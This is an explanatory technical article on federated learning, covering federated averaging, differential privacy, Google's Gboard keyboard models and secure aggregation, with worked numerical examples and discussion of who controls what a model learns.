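# Federated learning as a precedent for sharing control over what an AI model learns

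## Federated learning and the idea of write authority

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the phones or institutions holding it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A central computer averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and sends out the new version for another round of training. Google researchers coined the name in 2016, and the company used the method in its phone keyboard. Apple and Meta later built their own systems, and hospitals, drug companies and banks have tried a version designed for small groups of institutions.

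The contributions come from people and organisations that do not work for the operator, sometimes millions of them. That makes federated learning an obvious precedent for AI assistants that keep learning from their users after release. Everyone's data shapes the model, but whether everyone also helps decide what it becomes depends on who can do what at each step of training.

### What training changes

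A model such as a keyboard's word predictor consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a neural network, most parameters are weights. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) defines weights as numbers that set the strength of the connections between neurons, the network's simple computing units. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues, gave federated learning its name. One small image classifier in that paper had 1,663,370 parameters.

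Training sets these parameters automatically. It runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error, and works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error. It then moves every parameter a small step in that direction. After many thousands of repetitions, the model can do its task. Typing is a convenient source of examples because the right answer for each prediction is the word the person typed next.

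A change to a model's parameters lasts and can affect every later output for everyone who receives the model. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, contrasts this with keeping facts in a separate memory that the model consults, where an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining. It therefore recommends trying memory first and updating parameters less often, with tests around each update to catch lost abilities. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model whose parameters keep changing after release could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour, either because someone deliberately fed it corrupt data or because new learning erased its safety training.

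### One round of federated learning

McMahan and colleagues called the participating devices clients and the coordinating machine the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides a typical round into five steps. First, the server selects clients that meet its conditions; a phone might check in only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, each selected client downloads the current parameters and a training program. Third, the client runs the program on its local data to compute an update, which is the change that local training makes to the parameters. Fourth, the server collects and combines the updates, sometimes dropping slow clients once enough others have reported. Fifth, the server applies the combined update to the shared model. The round then repeats until the engineer in charge stops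 the process. On phones, a full training run usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

The combining rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, is a mean in which each client counts in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. In terms of updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is a parameter's value at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that client, and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round.

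Suppose a parameter stands at 0.50 and three phones take part. One has 100 examples and proposes +0.10. Another has 300 and proposes −0.02. The last has 600 and proposes +0.05. Their shares of the 1,000 examples are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the change is

$$0.1(0.10) + 0.3(-0.02) + 0.6(0.05) = 0.010 - 0.006 + 0.030 = +0.034$$

and the parameter moves to 0.534. No phone gets the value it computed. The phone with 300 examples proposed a decrease and the parameter rose anyway, though without that phone it would have risen by 0.057.

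Averaging separately trained networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same downloaded model. The method also lets each client take many training steps before reporting back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

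### Phones and institutions

There are two main kinds of federation. Cross-device federations link up to ten billion phones or other devices, while cross-silo federations typically link 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues list the practical differences. In a cross-device federation, the server does not address phones individually, each phone is expected to help train a given model perhaps once, and 5 per cent or more of the phones in a round are expected to drop out. In a cross-silo federation, the server can address each institution individually, and institutions have reliable connections and often take part in every round.

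That affects control as well as engineering. A hospital can sign a contract and ask who will own the finished model, and the other members will notice if it withdraws. The owner of one phone among millions has no comparable bargaining power. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, drew on a workshop and interviews with practitioners and found two common arrangements: a company that runs the whole system in-house, as Google does, and a consortium of institutions. In both, they write, whoever controls the central server "wields considerable power". That party runs the aggregation, schedules the updates and may also have a say in who owns the resulting model.

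### Seven powers over a model

Write authority is the power to cause a lasting change in a model. The phrase follows computing, where permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it. In federated learning, write authority divides into seven powers, which different parties can hold.

| Power | What it involves | Who usually holds it in a phone system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Deciding what the model should learn and writing the training program | The operator's engineers |
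| Admitting contributors | Setting the conditions for taking part and picking clients for each round | The server's operator |
| Proposing a change | Computing an update from local data and sending it | The client, running the operator's program |
| Inspecting it | Examining an individual update before it counts | The server's operator, unless cryptography or trusted hardware hides the update |
| Combining or rejecting it | Fixing the averaging rule and discarding unwanted updates | The server's operator |
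| Releasing the result | Testing candidate models and putting one into use | The owner of the application |
| Refusing or reversing it | Declining to take part, or undoing a released change | Users can decline to take part; the application's owner can undo a release |

Release is separate from training. Phones receive half-trained versions of the model but do not use them to make live predictions. The engineer trains several versions with different settings and picks good candidates. The engineer then sends one through manual checks, a trial against the old model on some devices, and a gradual rollout that the company can reverse. Avent and colleagues note that the same launch process would apply to a model trained entirely in a data centre. Federation therefore gives clients no extra power at this stage.

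Users also have little control over the changes they propose. The operator's program derives each update from whatever text the user has typed, to serve a goal the operator chose, and the user neither writes the update nor sees it. Someone who dislikes how a model behaves can propose the opposite behaviour only by producing different data and hoping that it changes the model.

Avent and colleagues point out that even in peer-to-peer systems, where clients exchange parameters directly without a central server, someone must still decide which model to train and with which algorithm, and take responsibility when it fails. They suggest that a central authority might do this, or the client that proposed the task, or all the clients by consensus. Only consensus would spread the choice of task across the federation.

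### Owning data, reading data and changing the model

A person can own data without controlling what a model learns from it. The same photo library could train a model to predict which pictures people will look at again or which ones they will share, and the owner of the photos doesn't choose which. In *Publications*, the annotated list of his legal scholarship, Veale summarises his argument from a 2025 chapter that large firms need data less and less. He writes that, in the right conditions, "the ability to orchestrate a protocol" can replace data, provided the firm can also make users adhere to that protocol. In another chapter, he asks how far people can shape the computations their phones join, and whether the law should help them refuse.

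Read access is also separate from write authority. An operator can change a model using text that it never sees, which is the attraction of federated learning. The separation is imperfect because updates carry traces of the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues observe that in one simple kind of word model, the non-zero entries of an update can be used to tell exactly which words the user typed. The European Union warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. It is also possible to read a model without being able to change it for others. An attacker who takes over a phone can copy the parameters of the model on it, but copying them changes nothing on anyone else's phone.

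### Limits on what one contributor can change

Most privacy techniques restrict reading. Clipping and differential privacy also restrict writing, since they limit how far any one client can move the model.

Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit. An update is a list of changes, one for each parameter, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a limit $L$, the server or client replaces $\Delta_k$ by

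$$\Delta_k \times \min\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

so that an update twice as long as the limit comes out half as long and points the same way. In the three-phone example, a limit of 0.05 would cut the +0.10 proposal to +0.05 and the combined change from +0.034 to +0.029.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can alter what an operator releases. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Take two collections of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one includes all the records of a particular client and the other includes none of them. A training procedure $A$ that involves some randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

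$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Adding or removing one person can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values mean more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is about 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ it exceeds 22,000. In the usual method, the server clips the updates, adds them together and adds enough random noise to mask any single client's update. The guarantee therefore depends on the server adding the noise.

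Under a strong guarantee, the model must come out nearly the same whether or not a given person took part. This protects the person but also limits their write authority, since neither contributing nor abstaining changes the model much.

Training runs for many rounds, so its designers need to add up the privacy loss, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are awkward to add. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proposed a more convenient measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which uses a single number $\rho$. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is with one dataset than with its neighbour. Under $\rho$-zCDP, this loss resembles a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$, which makes large losses very unlikely. The formal condition uses the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two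 probability distributions and has a parameter $\alpha$, called its order. For every $\alpha$ above 1, the divergence between the results on neighbouring datasets must be at most $\rho\alpha$.

The values of $\rho$ add across computations. If one person can shift a released number by at most $s$, adding bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $\rho = s^2/2\sigma^2$. Noise with a standard deviation ten times $s$ therefore gives a $\rho$ of 0.005, and twenty such releases total 0.1. Bun and Steinke also give a conversion to the older measure, $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, a $\rho$ of 0.1 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.1.

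### Curious servers, malicious servers and fake clients

Many privacy guarantees depend on how the server's operator behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but whoever runs it tries to learn what they can from the data it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google researchers, compares this to an attacker who can store and analyse everything that arrives but cannot install new code. A malicious server may depart from the protocol, for example by tampering with the training or leaving out the noise meant to protect privacy.

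In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. An outsider can use fake clients to outweigh the honest ones, and a malicious operator can use them to expose a real client's update. Suppose the server's operator in the earlier example can see only the combined change of +0.034, but invented the phones with 100 and 300 examples. The operator knows that these phones contributed +0.010 and −0.006, so it can subtract them to get +0.030, then divide by the remaining phone's share of 0.6 to recover that phone's private update, +0.05. Phone users therefore have to trust the operator to assemble each group fairly. Daly and colleagues still listed scalable defences against such attacks as an open problem in 2024.

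Honesty in this technical sense means only that the server follows the protocol. An honest server can still train a model that its clients would have voted against.

### Contributing and abstaining

Clients arguably hold some write authority, because every change made in a round starts from their updates and training would stop if enough of them stayed away. But the operator writes the program that produces the updates, picks the participants, sets the averaging rule and decides what to release. According to Daly and colleagues, users of federated learning systems on phones between 2017 and 2020 could choose whether to take part and potentially inspect the software and network traffic on their own devices. One person opting out changes little, though, because the system expects dropouts and can draw on millions of other phones.

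Whether clients in federated learning hold write authority, or only the power to contribute and to abstain, may differ between a phone owner and a hospital. The answer may also be changing, since Daly and colleagues propose a new definition of federated learning that would let clients control which programs may process their data. A client with that control could accept one task and refuse another, but someone else would still decide which tasks to offer.

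## How Google's keyboard model was trained on phones

Federated learning had its first large commercial trial in Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, which had more than a billion installs in 2018. In *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), Yang, Andrew and colleagues used the method to improve the keyboard's search suggestions. Google refined the system over the next several years and has now begun to replace it. In the new system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), phones upload encrypted text and protected servers do the training.

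The keyboard's best-known model predicts the next word. After "I love you", it might offer "and", "too" and "so much". *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes training a neural network with 1.4 million parameters and a 10,000-word vocabulary to make these predictions. Training involved about 1.5 million phones and ran for 3,000 rounds over four to five days.

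Google also trained the same network in a data centre on 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. On text stored on phones, the federated network's top suggestion was right 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the data-centre version and 12.5 per cent for the older system, which counted short word sequences. In live use the two networks performed almost equally, although the federated one had trained on less than a tenth as many sentences. The federated network had better data. It learned from text that Google did not collect, typed in all kinds of apps, while the data-centre version learned from short snippets typed only in Google's own apps.

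### One round, step by step

Before any phone takes part, Google's engineers write a program that sets the network's design, the stored text it trains on, the size of each training step and the number of phones per round. The server accepts the program only if other engineers have reviewed the code and it passes tests in simulation, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019). Every new use in Gboard also needs a privacy review, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). These checks divide power within Google by letting colleagues block a model that the engineers want.

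To help train the 2018 next-word model, a phone had to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It also needed 2 gigabytes of memory, a location in North America and a keyboard set to US English. Google chooses these conditions, and they affect whose language the model learns. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that most people in some countries rarely have an unmetered connection. An Android security check also helps keep out fake devices and altered apps.

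The server picks connected phones at random and tells the others when to try again. Early rounds used a few hundred phones, and later models used 6,500. The early system invited about 30 per cent more phones than it needed, because 6 to 10 per cent dropped out and others were slow. Google's software controls the invitations, but the owner can remove a phone from a round by unplugging it or picking it up.

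Each selected phone trains its copy of the model on the owner's stored typing. In the differentially private models, the phone then clips its update to a limit set by Google's engineers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tried adjusting the limit automatically to match the median length of the updates. With that method, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They eventually used automatic adjustment only in small trial runs to find a good limit, and kept that limit fixed afterward.

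The phone sends its clipped update to the server, which adds it to a sum held in memory and discards the original. If too few updates arrive in time, the server abandons the round. A Google team separate from Gboard runs this service. Gboard's engineers can see the combined model after every round, but internal access controls stop them from seeing individual updates. For a few models, Google also used secure aggregation, which cryptographically hides each update from the server.

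The server then adds noise and takes an average:

$$\text{change}_t=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_k \Delta'_k+\text{noise}_t\right)$$

Here $\Delta'_k$ is the clipped update from phone $k$, and $m$ is the number of phones the engineers specified. Unlike ordinary federated averaging, this formula gives no extra weight to phones with more text. The server multiplies the result by a step size, adds some of the change from earlier rounds and updates the model. Engineers choose the step size, how much of the earlier change to add and the amount of noise.

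After the last round, the engineers test the model on text stored on phones, then compare it with the old model in a live trial. They measure typing speed, how often people pick a suggestion and how often they correct a word. Users supply this evidence just by typing, but Google decides which measures matter and whether to launch the new model.

### Noise that cancels out

Google first clipped updates and added noise to a Gboard model in 2020, for Spanish users in Spain, but it could not offer a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. The usual mathematics requires a random sample of the whole population in each round. If nobody can tell who took part, less noise is enough to protect each person. When $k$ people are chosen at random from $n$, the designer can multiply the noise by $k/n$. Google's server could not draw such a sample because it could choose only among phones that were charging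 on wi-fi.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* with an algorithm called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). Its privacy guarantee holds whatever order the data arrive in. McMahan and Thakurta (2022) explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that training depends mainly on the running total of the updates, so a single round can be very noisy as long as much of the noise cancels later. The server adds noise in one round and subtracts the same noise in a later one.

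Suppose training lasts eight rounds. The server keeps a sum for each round, for each pair of rounds (1–2, 3–4 and so on), for each block of four and for all eight, and it adds a separate piece of noise to each sum. To find the running total after round 7, the server adds the sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. After round 8, it uses the single sum for rounds 1–8. The change it applies in round 8 is the difference between these two totals, which removes the three old pieces of noise and adds one new piece.

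Each update now enters four sums, so each piece of noise must be larger to hide it, but the block method still reduces total noise by a larger factor as training gets longer. Suppose one unit of noise is needed to hide one phone's update in one round, and each phone contributes once. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so fresh noise in each of 2,048 rounds would leave about 45 units in the running total. With the block method, each update enters 12 sums, so each piece of noise must be $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, units. But the running total never contains more than 11 pieces, so its noise is at most about 11.5 units.

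Google launched its first DP-FTRL model in February 2022, again for Spanish in Spain. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round, and the model's $\rho$ was 0.81. McMahan and Thakurta knew of no earlier production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee.

Later versions of the algorithm calculate a better pattern of noise instead of using fixed blocks. One of them cut $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24 with every other setting unchanged, according to McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*. That version needs enough memory for hundreds of copies of the model, but their own variant performs nearly as well with enough for about four copies.

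### Limits on one phone's influence

DP-FTRL still needs a limit on how often each phone contributes. If the clipping limit is $L$ and a phone takes part $c$ times, it can add at most $cL$ to the total of all updates, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that amount. The spacing between a phone's contributions also matters, because two that are close together are more likely to fall into the same sums and reinforce each other.

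Google controls both with a timer on each phone, which makes the phone wait between one and six days before contributing again. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues lengthened the wait from 24 to 144 hours. This raised the minimum gap between a phone's contributions from 313 rounds to 526, and $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

The same limits cap how much one phone can change the model. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 830,000 phones were available to train the model for Portugal, which took 530 rounds. At 6,500 phones per round, that makes about 3.4 million contributions. No phone made more than 8 of them, so one phone supplied at most 2.3 in every million. Brazil had about 16.6 million phones and 3,600 rounds, which makes 23.4 million contributions. No phone there made more than 3, or 0.13 in every million. The maximum share for one phone was therefore about 18 times as large in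 Portugal as in Brazil. Phone owners in Portugal also had weaker privacy, with a $\rho$ of 1.86 compared with 0.45 in Brazil.

Even in Portugal, one person's typing could teach the model almost nothing. A turn of phrase affects the predictions only if updates from many phones favor it. The engineers also fix the model's vocabulary at between 10,000 and 30,000 words. Typing can change how likely the model is to suggest a word in that vocabulary, but it cannot add new ones. Google uses a separate federated process to discover new words.

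The cap is much weaker against a group. Ten phones working together can shift the total ten times as far as one. Since $\rho$ grows with the square of that shift, the Spanish model's 0.35 becomes 35 for the group, which is too high to be a useful limit. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that content farms could use genuine phones to steer a model, and said they had not addressed this.

The limits also depend on the phone's software following the rules, because the phone clips its own updates and keeps its own timer. Xu and colleagues offer their privacy guarantee only for "well-behaved clients". A phone with altered software could send larger updates more often unless some other check stopped it.

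### Accuracy and privacy of the released models

Xu and colleagues tested their private next-word models in live trials against the models Gboard was already using. They measured accuracy as the share of predictions that matched the word the user finally typed.

| New model | Previous model | Change in accuracy | Most contributions by one phone | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | Word-sequence counts | +12.49% | 4 | 0.48 |
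| English, UK | Word-sequence counts | +7.72% | 4 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Word-sequence counts | +7.82% | 8 | 1.86 |
| Spanish, Spain | Private network ($\rho$ = 0.81) | +0.48% | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, US | Non-private network | +0.11% | 7 | 1.31 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | Non-private network | +0.15% | 2 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | Non-private network | +0.29% | 3 | 0.45 |

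The large European gains came from replacing word counts with neural networks. The US and Brazilian results are better evidence of how privacy affects performance, because the private models there replaced networks trained without noise. Accuracy rose slightly in both countries, although US users picked the suggestions 0.3 to 0.4 per cent less often. Pre-training on public text helped the private models perform about as well as the networks they replaced.

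*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty such models in at least 15 countries by February 2024. Their $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion. A newer model for Brazil had the lowest $\varepsilon$. Its training used more than 12,000 phones per round and allowed each phone to join at most 2 of 2,000 rounds.

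The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 at the lower end of the range and about 880,000 at the upper end, where the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Xu and Zhang call an $\varepsilon$ of 10 reasonable and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 strong, and they cite tests suggesting that real models leak less than the worst case allows. The guarantee also covers each device separately, so a person who types on two phones gets less protection.

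In 2023 Google began requiring differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained on user data. The rule binds its engineers, but Google wrote the rule and only Google could check that it was applied on its servers.

### What phone owners could do

Federated learning is on by default, but users can turn it off in the keyboard's privacy settings, according to Google's current help page, *Learn how Gboard gets better*. The 2018 data-centre model, by contrast, used snippets only from people who had chosen to share them. In an earlier version of the help page, Google also described a separate method that learned from speech in real time, and said that users could not turn it off.

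Opting out affects only future rounds. Users can delete the text that Gboard has stored on their phones, but nobody can later subtract one person's contribution from the model, because the server protects privacy by discarding each update after adding it to the sum.

Phone owners would have more influence if many of them opted out together, especially in a small population. With 830,000 phones in Portugal and 6,500 used per round, the longest possible gap between one phone's contributions is about 128 rounds. If half the owners opted out, it would fall to 64. Google would then have to accept weaker privacy, add more noise or train on fewer phones per round. But each owner can opt out only their own phone, and Gboard gives users no way to organise.

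Owners could examine the software on their own phones to check whether protections such as secure aggregation were in use, but only "with substantial effort", as Daly and colleagues put it in 2026. Google had published the source code for some of its federated systems but not the rest, Daly and colleagues note in their 2024 review. Owners could not verify what the server did, including whether it added the noise.

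Users also had no say in what the model should learn, how much accuracy to give up for privacy, or which version to release. Someone who disliked a new model could switch to another keyboard, but that would not change the model for everyone else.

### Learning from text that no user typed

Gboard models also learn from public text, which engineers use to pre-train them in a data centre before sending them to phones. Xu and colleagues used C4, a large collection of web pages, and found that this saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. Shorter training on phones also improves privacy, because each phone contributes fewer times.

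Web pages don't read much like text messages. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, one of Google's large language models, to produce text that was closer to them. They first prompted it to pick out the C4 pages on topics people were likely to discuss on their phones, and kept about 17 per cent of the collection. They then used it to turn a fifth of those pages into chats, which gave about 10 million conversations.

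They also had the model invent another 30 million conversations. Each prompt gave a person's age and gender, a chat app, a time and a day. The model proposed people this person might write to and topics to write about, then wrote the messages. These invented chats lacked variety and contained only 79 per cent of the keyboard model's vocabulary. Combining them with the converted chats and the filtered web pages raised that share to 99.9 per cent.

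Wu and colleagues compared a keyboard model pre-trained on this mixture with one pre-trained on ordinary C4. Before either had trained on phones, the first model's accuracy on real users' typing was higher by a relative 22.8 per cent in the United States and 19.0 per cent in India. Most of that lead disappeared once both models had trained on phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the final accuracy as only slightly higher and calls training on user data "still critical" for launching these models.

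Synthetic text nevertheless shifts some control over what the model learns from users to developers. Wu and colleagues could not look at real messages, so they wrote the prompts from common sense. Their assumptions about who texts whom, and about what, shaped the model before any phone contributed, and opting out of federated learning does not change them. Google's staff can also read and edit synthetic text before training on it, which they cannot do with the typing stored on phones.

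Xu and Zhang describe how Google has also used small models trained on phones to help judge which examples of synthetic text best resemble real typing. Google then gives those examples more weight when training the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Users' typing can therefore influence a model that is never trained on their phones, through a scoring method that Google designs.

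## Secure aggregation: combining updates the server cannot read

For most Gboard models, phone owners had to trust Google not to look at their updates before its server added them together. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that makes this trust unnecessary, at least while the server behaves as the protocol's designers expect. It lets the server compute the sum of many updates without being able to read any single one.

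### What one update reveals

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted Gboard's next-word model from the app and worked out how to recover typed text from an update to it. The model's last layer has one parameter for each of the 9,502 words in its vocabulary, which raises or lowers that word's score in every prediction. Training pushes up the scores of words the person typed and pushes down the rest. After one pass over the text, the parameter for word $k$ has changed by

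$$\text{change}_k = \eta \sum_t \left(y_{t,k} - p_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the model gave to word $k$ at position $t$, and $y_{t,k}$ is 1 if the person typed that word there and 0 otherwise. Every term is negative if the person never typed the word, but the parameter usually increases by almost a full step if they did.

Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private" with a step size of 0.001. Of these parameters, only the six for the words in that sentence moved in the direction that marks a typed word, each by about 0.001.

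To recover the word order, they gave the updated model each recovered word as a possible opening and had it complete the sentence using only the other recovered words. They ranked the resulting sentences by how much more likely each was under the updated model than under the old one, since training on a sentence makes it more likely. The method worked best when the phone had made many training passes over its text. In tests on batches of 16 to 256 text messages from a public collection, they easily recovered the words at every batch size, except for names and slang outside the vocabulary. Adding noise on the phone gave little protection unless it was enough to badly damage the model.

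Updates from larger language models also reveal training text. A common attack starts with a random guess at the text, computes the update that guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until its update matches the real one. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), recent versions recover the text almost perfectly. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that clients can train while the main model stays fixed. The attack recovered training text even from very small adapters.

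### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most influential protocol for hiding each client's update from the server. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

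Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 9. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share the mask 70, and B and C share the mask 35. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around at 100 like the hours on a clock.

| Client | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 70 | 95 |
| B | 3 | − 20 + 35 | 18 |
| C | 9 | − 70 − 35 | 4 |

C's result is −96, which wraps around to 4. The server adds 95, 18 and 4 to get 117, which wraps around to 17, the sum of 5, 3 and 9. The server can't learn anything about A's value from 95 alone, because A's masks were equally likely to add up to anything from 0 to 99. In a real update, the phone converts each parameter's change to a whole number, then masks each number separately.

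Phones usually cannot contact one another directly, so they use Diffie-Hellman key agreement to agree on masks through the server without revealing the masks to it. In a small example, each phone raises 3 to a secret power, modulo 17, and publishes the result. Phone A chooses 6 and publishes 15. Phone B chooses 7 and publishes 11. A then raises 11 to the power 6, and B raises 15 to the power 7, again modulo 17, and both get 8. The server sees only 15 and 11. It could find the secret powers by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so at realistic sizes.

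Each pair then feeds its shared number into a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret into a long list of random-looking numbers. Both clients get the same list and use it as their mask, so they never have to send each other anything as long as the update.

### When a phone drops out

Suppose C disconnects before sending anything. The server adds 95 and 18 modulo 100 and gets 13, although A's and B's values sum to only 8. The extra 5 comes from the masks they shared with C, 70 and 35, which add up to 105, or 5 modulo 100. The server could ask A and B for those masks, but they might disconnect too, and the recovery would have to start again.

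Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any $t$ of them can rebuild it, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing. When $t$ is 2, the pieces are points on a straight line. If C's secret key is 42, C can pick a line that has height 42 at position 0 and rises by 10 at each step. The points at positions 1, 2 and 3 then have heights 52, 62 and 72. Any two of these points determine the line and its starting height of 42. One point alone does not reveal the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through it. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines, and the arithmetic again wraps around.

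Before anyone sends an update, each client gives pieces of its key to the other clients. If C drops out, the server gathers $t$ pieces of C's key from the remaining clients, rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 70 and 35, and removes them from the total.

This repair creates a new problem, because C may only have been slow. If its message, 4, arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can undo the masking by computing 4 + 70 + 35 = 109, which wraps around to 9, C's private value. A dishonest operator could learn any participant's value this way by falsely reporting that the participant had dropped out.

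So each client adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, and gives the other clients pieces of that mask as well. If the second masks are 11 for A, 42 for B and 60 for C, the clients now send 6, 60 and 64. The server requests pieces of the second mask for each client whose update arrived, and pieces of the key for each client that dropped out. An honest client never gives out both kinds of pieces for the same client.

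If C drops out, the server adds 6 and 60 to get 66, subtracts the second masks of A and B to get 13, and subtracts the leftover 5 to get 8. If C's 64 arrives late, removing the shared masks leaves 69, which still includes C's second mask, so C's update stays hidden.

### How many clients must survive

A malicious server could try to get both of C's secrets by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not. In the version of the protocol designed for such a server, clients therefore sign the list of survivors they received, and they help with the unmasking only after seeing $t$ signatures on that same list. To make the trick work, the server needs $t$ signatures on each of two different lists. Each honest client signs one list, but dishonest clients can sign both. If $d$ of the $n$ clients are dishonest, there are at most $n + d$ signatures to be had, so the trick is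 impossible whenever

$$2t > n + d$$

The server gets a result only if the number of remaining clients meets a threshold. With 1,000 clients, a threshold of 501 is enough if none of them help the server, so up to 499 can drop out. To guard against 333 clients who share what they know with the server, the threshold must rise to 667, and only 333 can drop out. The sum then includes updates from at least 334 honest clients.

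*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the protocol, without the signed lists. That version needed a threshold of two-thirds to protect against a server that lied about dropouts, even when no clients were helping the server.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof says that the server learns nothing about honest clients' updates except their sum. It depends on these conditions:

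- Attackers cannot break the cryptography. In particular, they cannot work out a pair's shared secret from the public keys. The proof for a malicious server also treats one of the mathematical functions in the protocol as if its outputs were perfectly random.
- Fewer than $t$ clients collude with an honest-but-curious server. For a malicious server, $2t$ must exceed $n + d$.
- Against a malicious server, clients can check that each public key belongs to another client. This takes a trusted registry of keys. Without one, the server must at least pass on everyone's keys honestly at the start.

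The registry is the hardest condition to meet on phones. Without it, a malicious server can pose as all of a client's partners, collect every piece of that client's secrets and read the client's update. Suliman and Leith object that the company running the server usually runs the registry too, so users still have to trust that company.

In the 2016 version, Bonawitz and colleagues accepted that phones might have no independent way to identify one another, but argued that the protocol was still worth using. An attacker would have to interfere while the phones exchanged keys. Someone who broke into the server afterward would gain nothing, even with a full record of the traffic. The key-exchange code is also short enough for outsiders to audit or for a trusted third party to run.

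Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum can still reveal training data. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack that recovers text from the sum by using a language model to propose likely sentences, then searching for the few whose updates together best match it. Older attacks of this kind break down as the sum covers more text, so large groups help, as does adding noise to the sum. Secure aggregation also does little to protect against other participants, who receive each new version of the model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack by a participant rather than the server.

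### The cost, and later designs

For 1,024 clients and an update of about a million 16-bit entries, the 2017 protocol makes each phone transfer 1.73 times as much data as sending the update openly. Most of the increase comes from the masked entries, which need 26 bits each to hold the sum of all 1,024 clients' values. The rest comes from keys and secret pieces, whose share grows with the number of clients. With 16,384 clients and the same update size, the factor is 3.62. It falls to 1.98 if the update is sixteen times as large, because the keys and secret pieces are then small by comparison.

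Dropouts are harder on the server, which has to recompute the masks between each missing client and every survivor. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the server's computing time for updates with 100,000 entries, using a prototype that ran on a single processor core:

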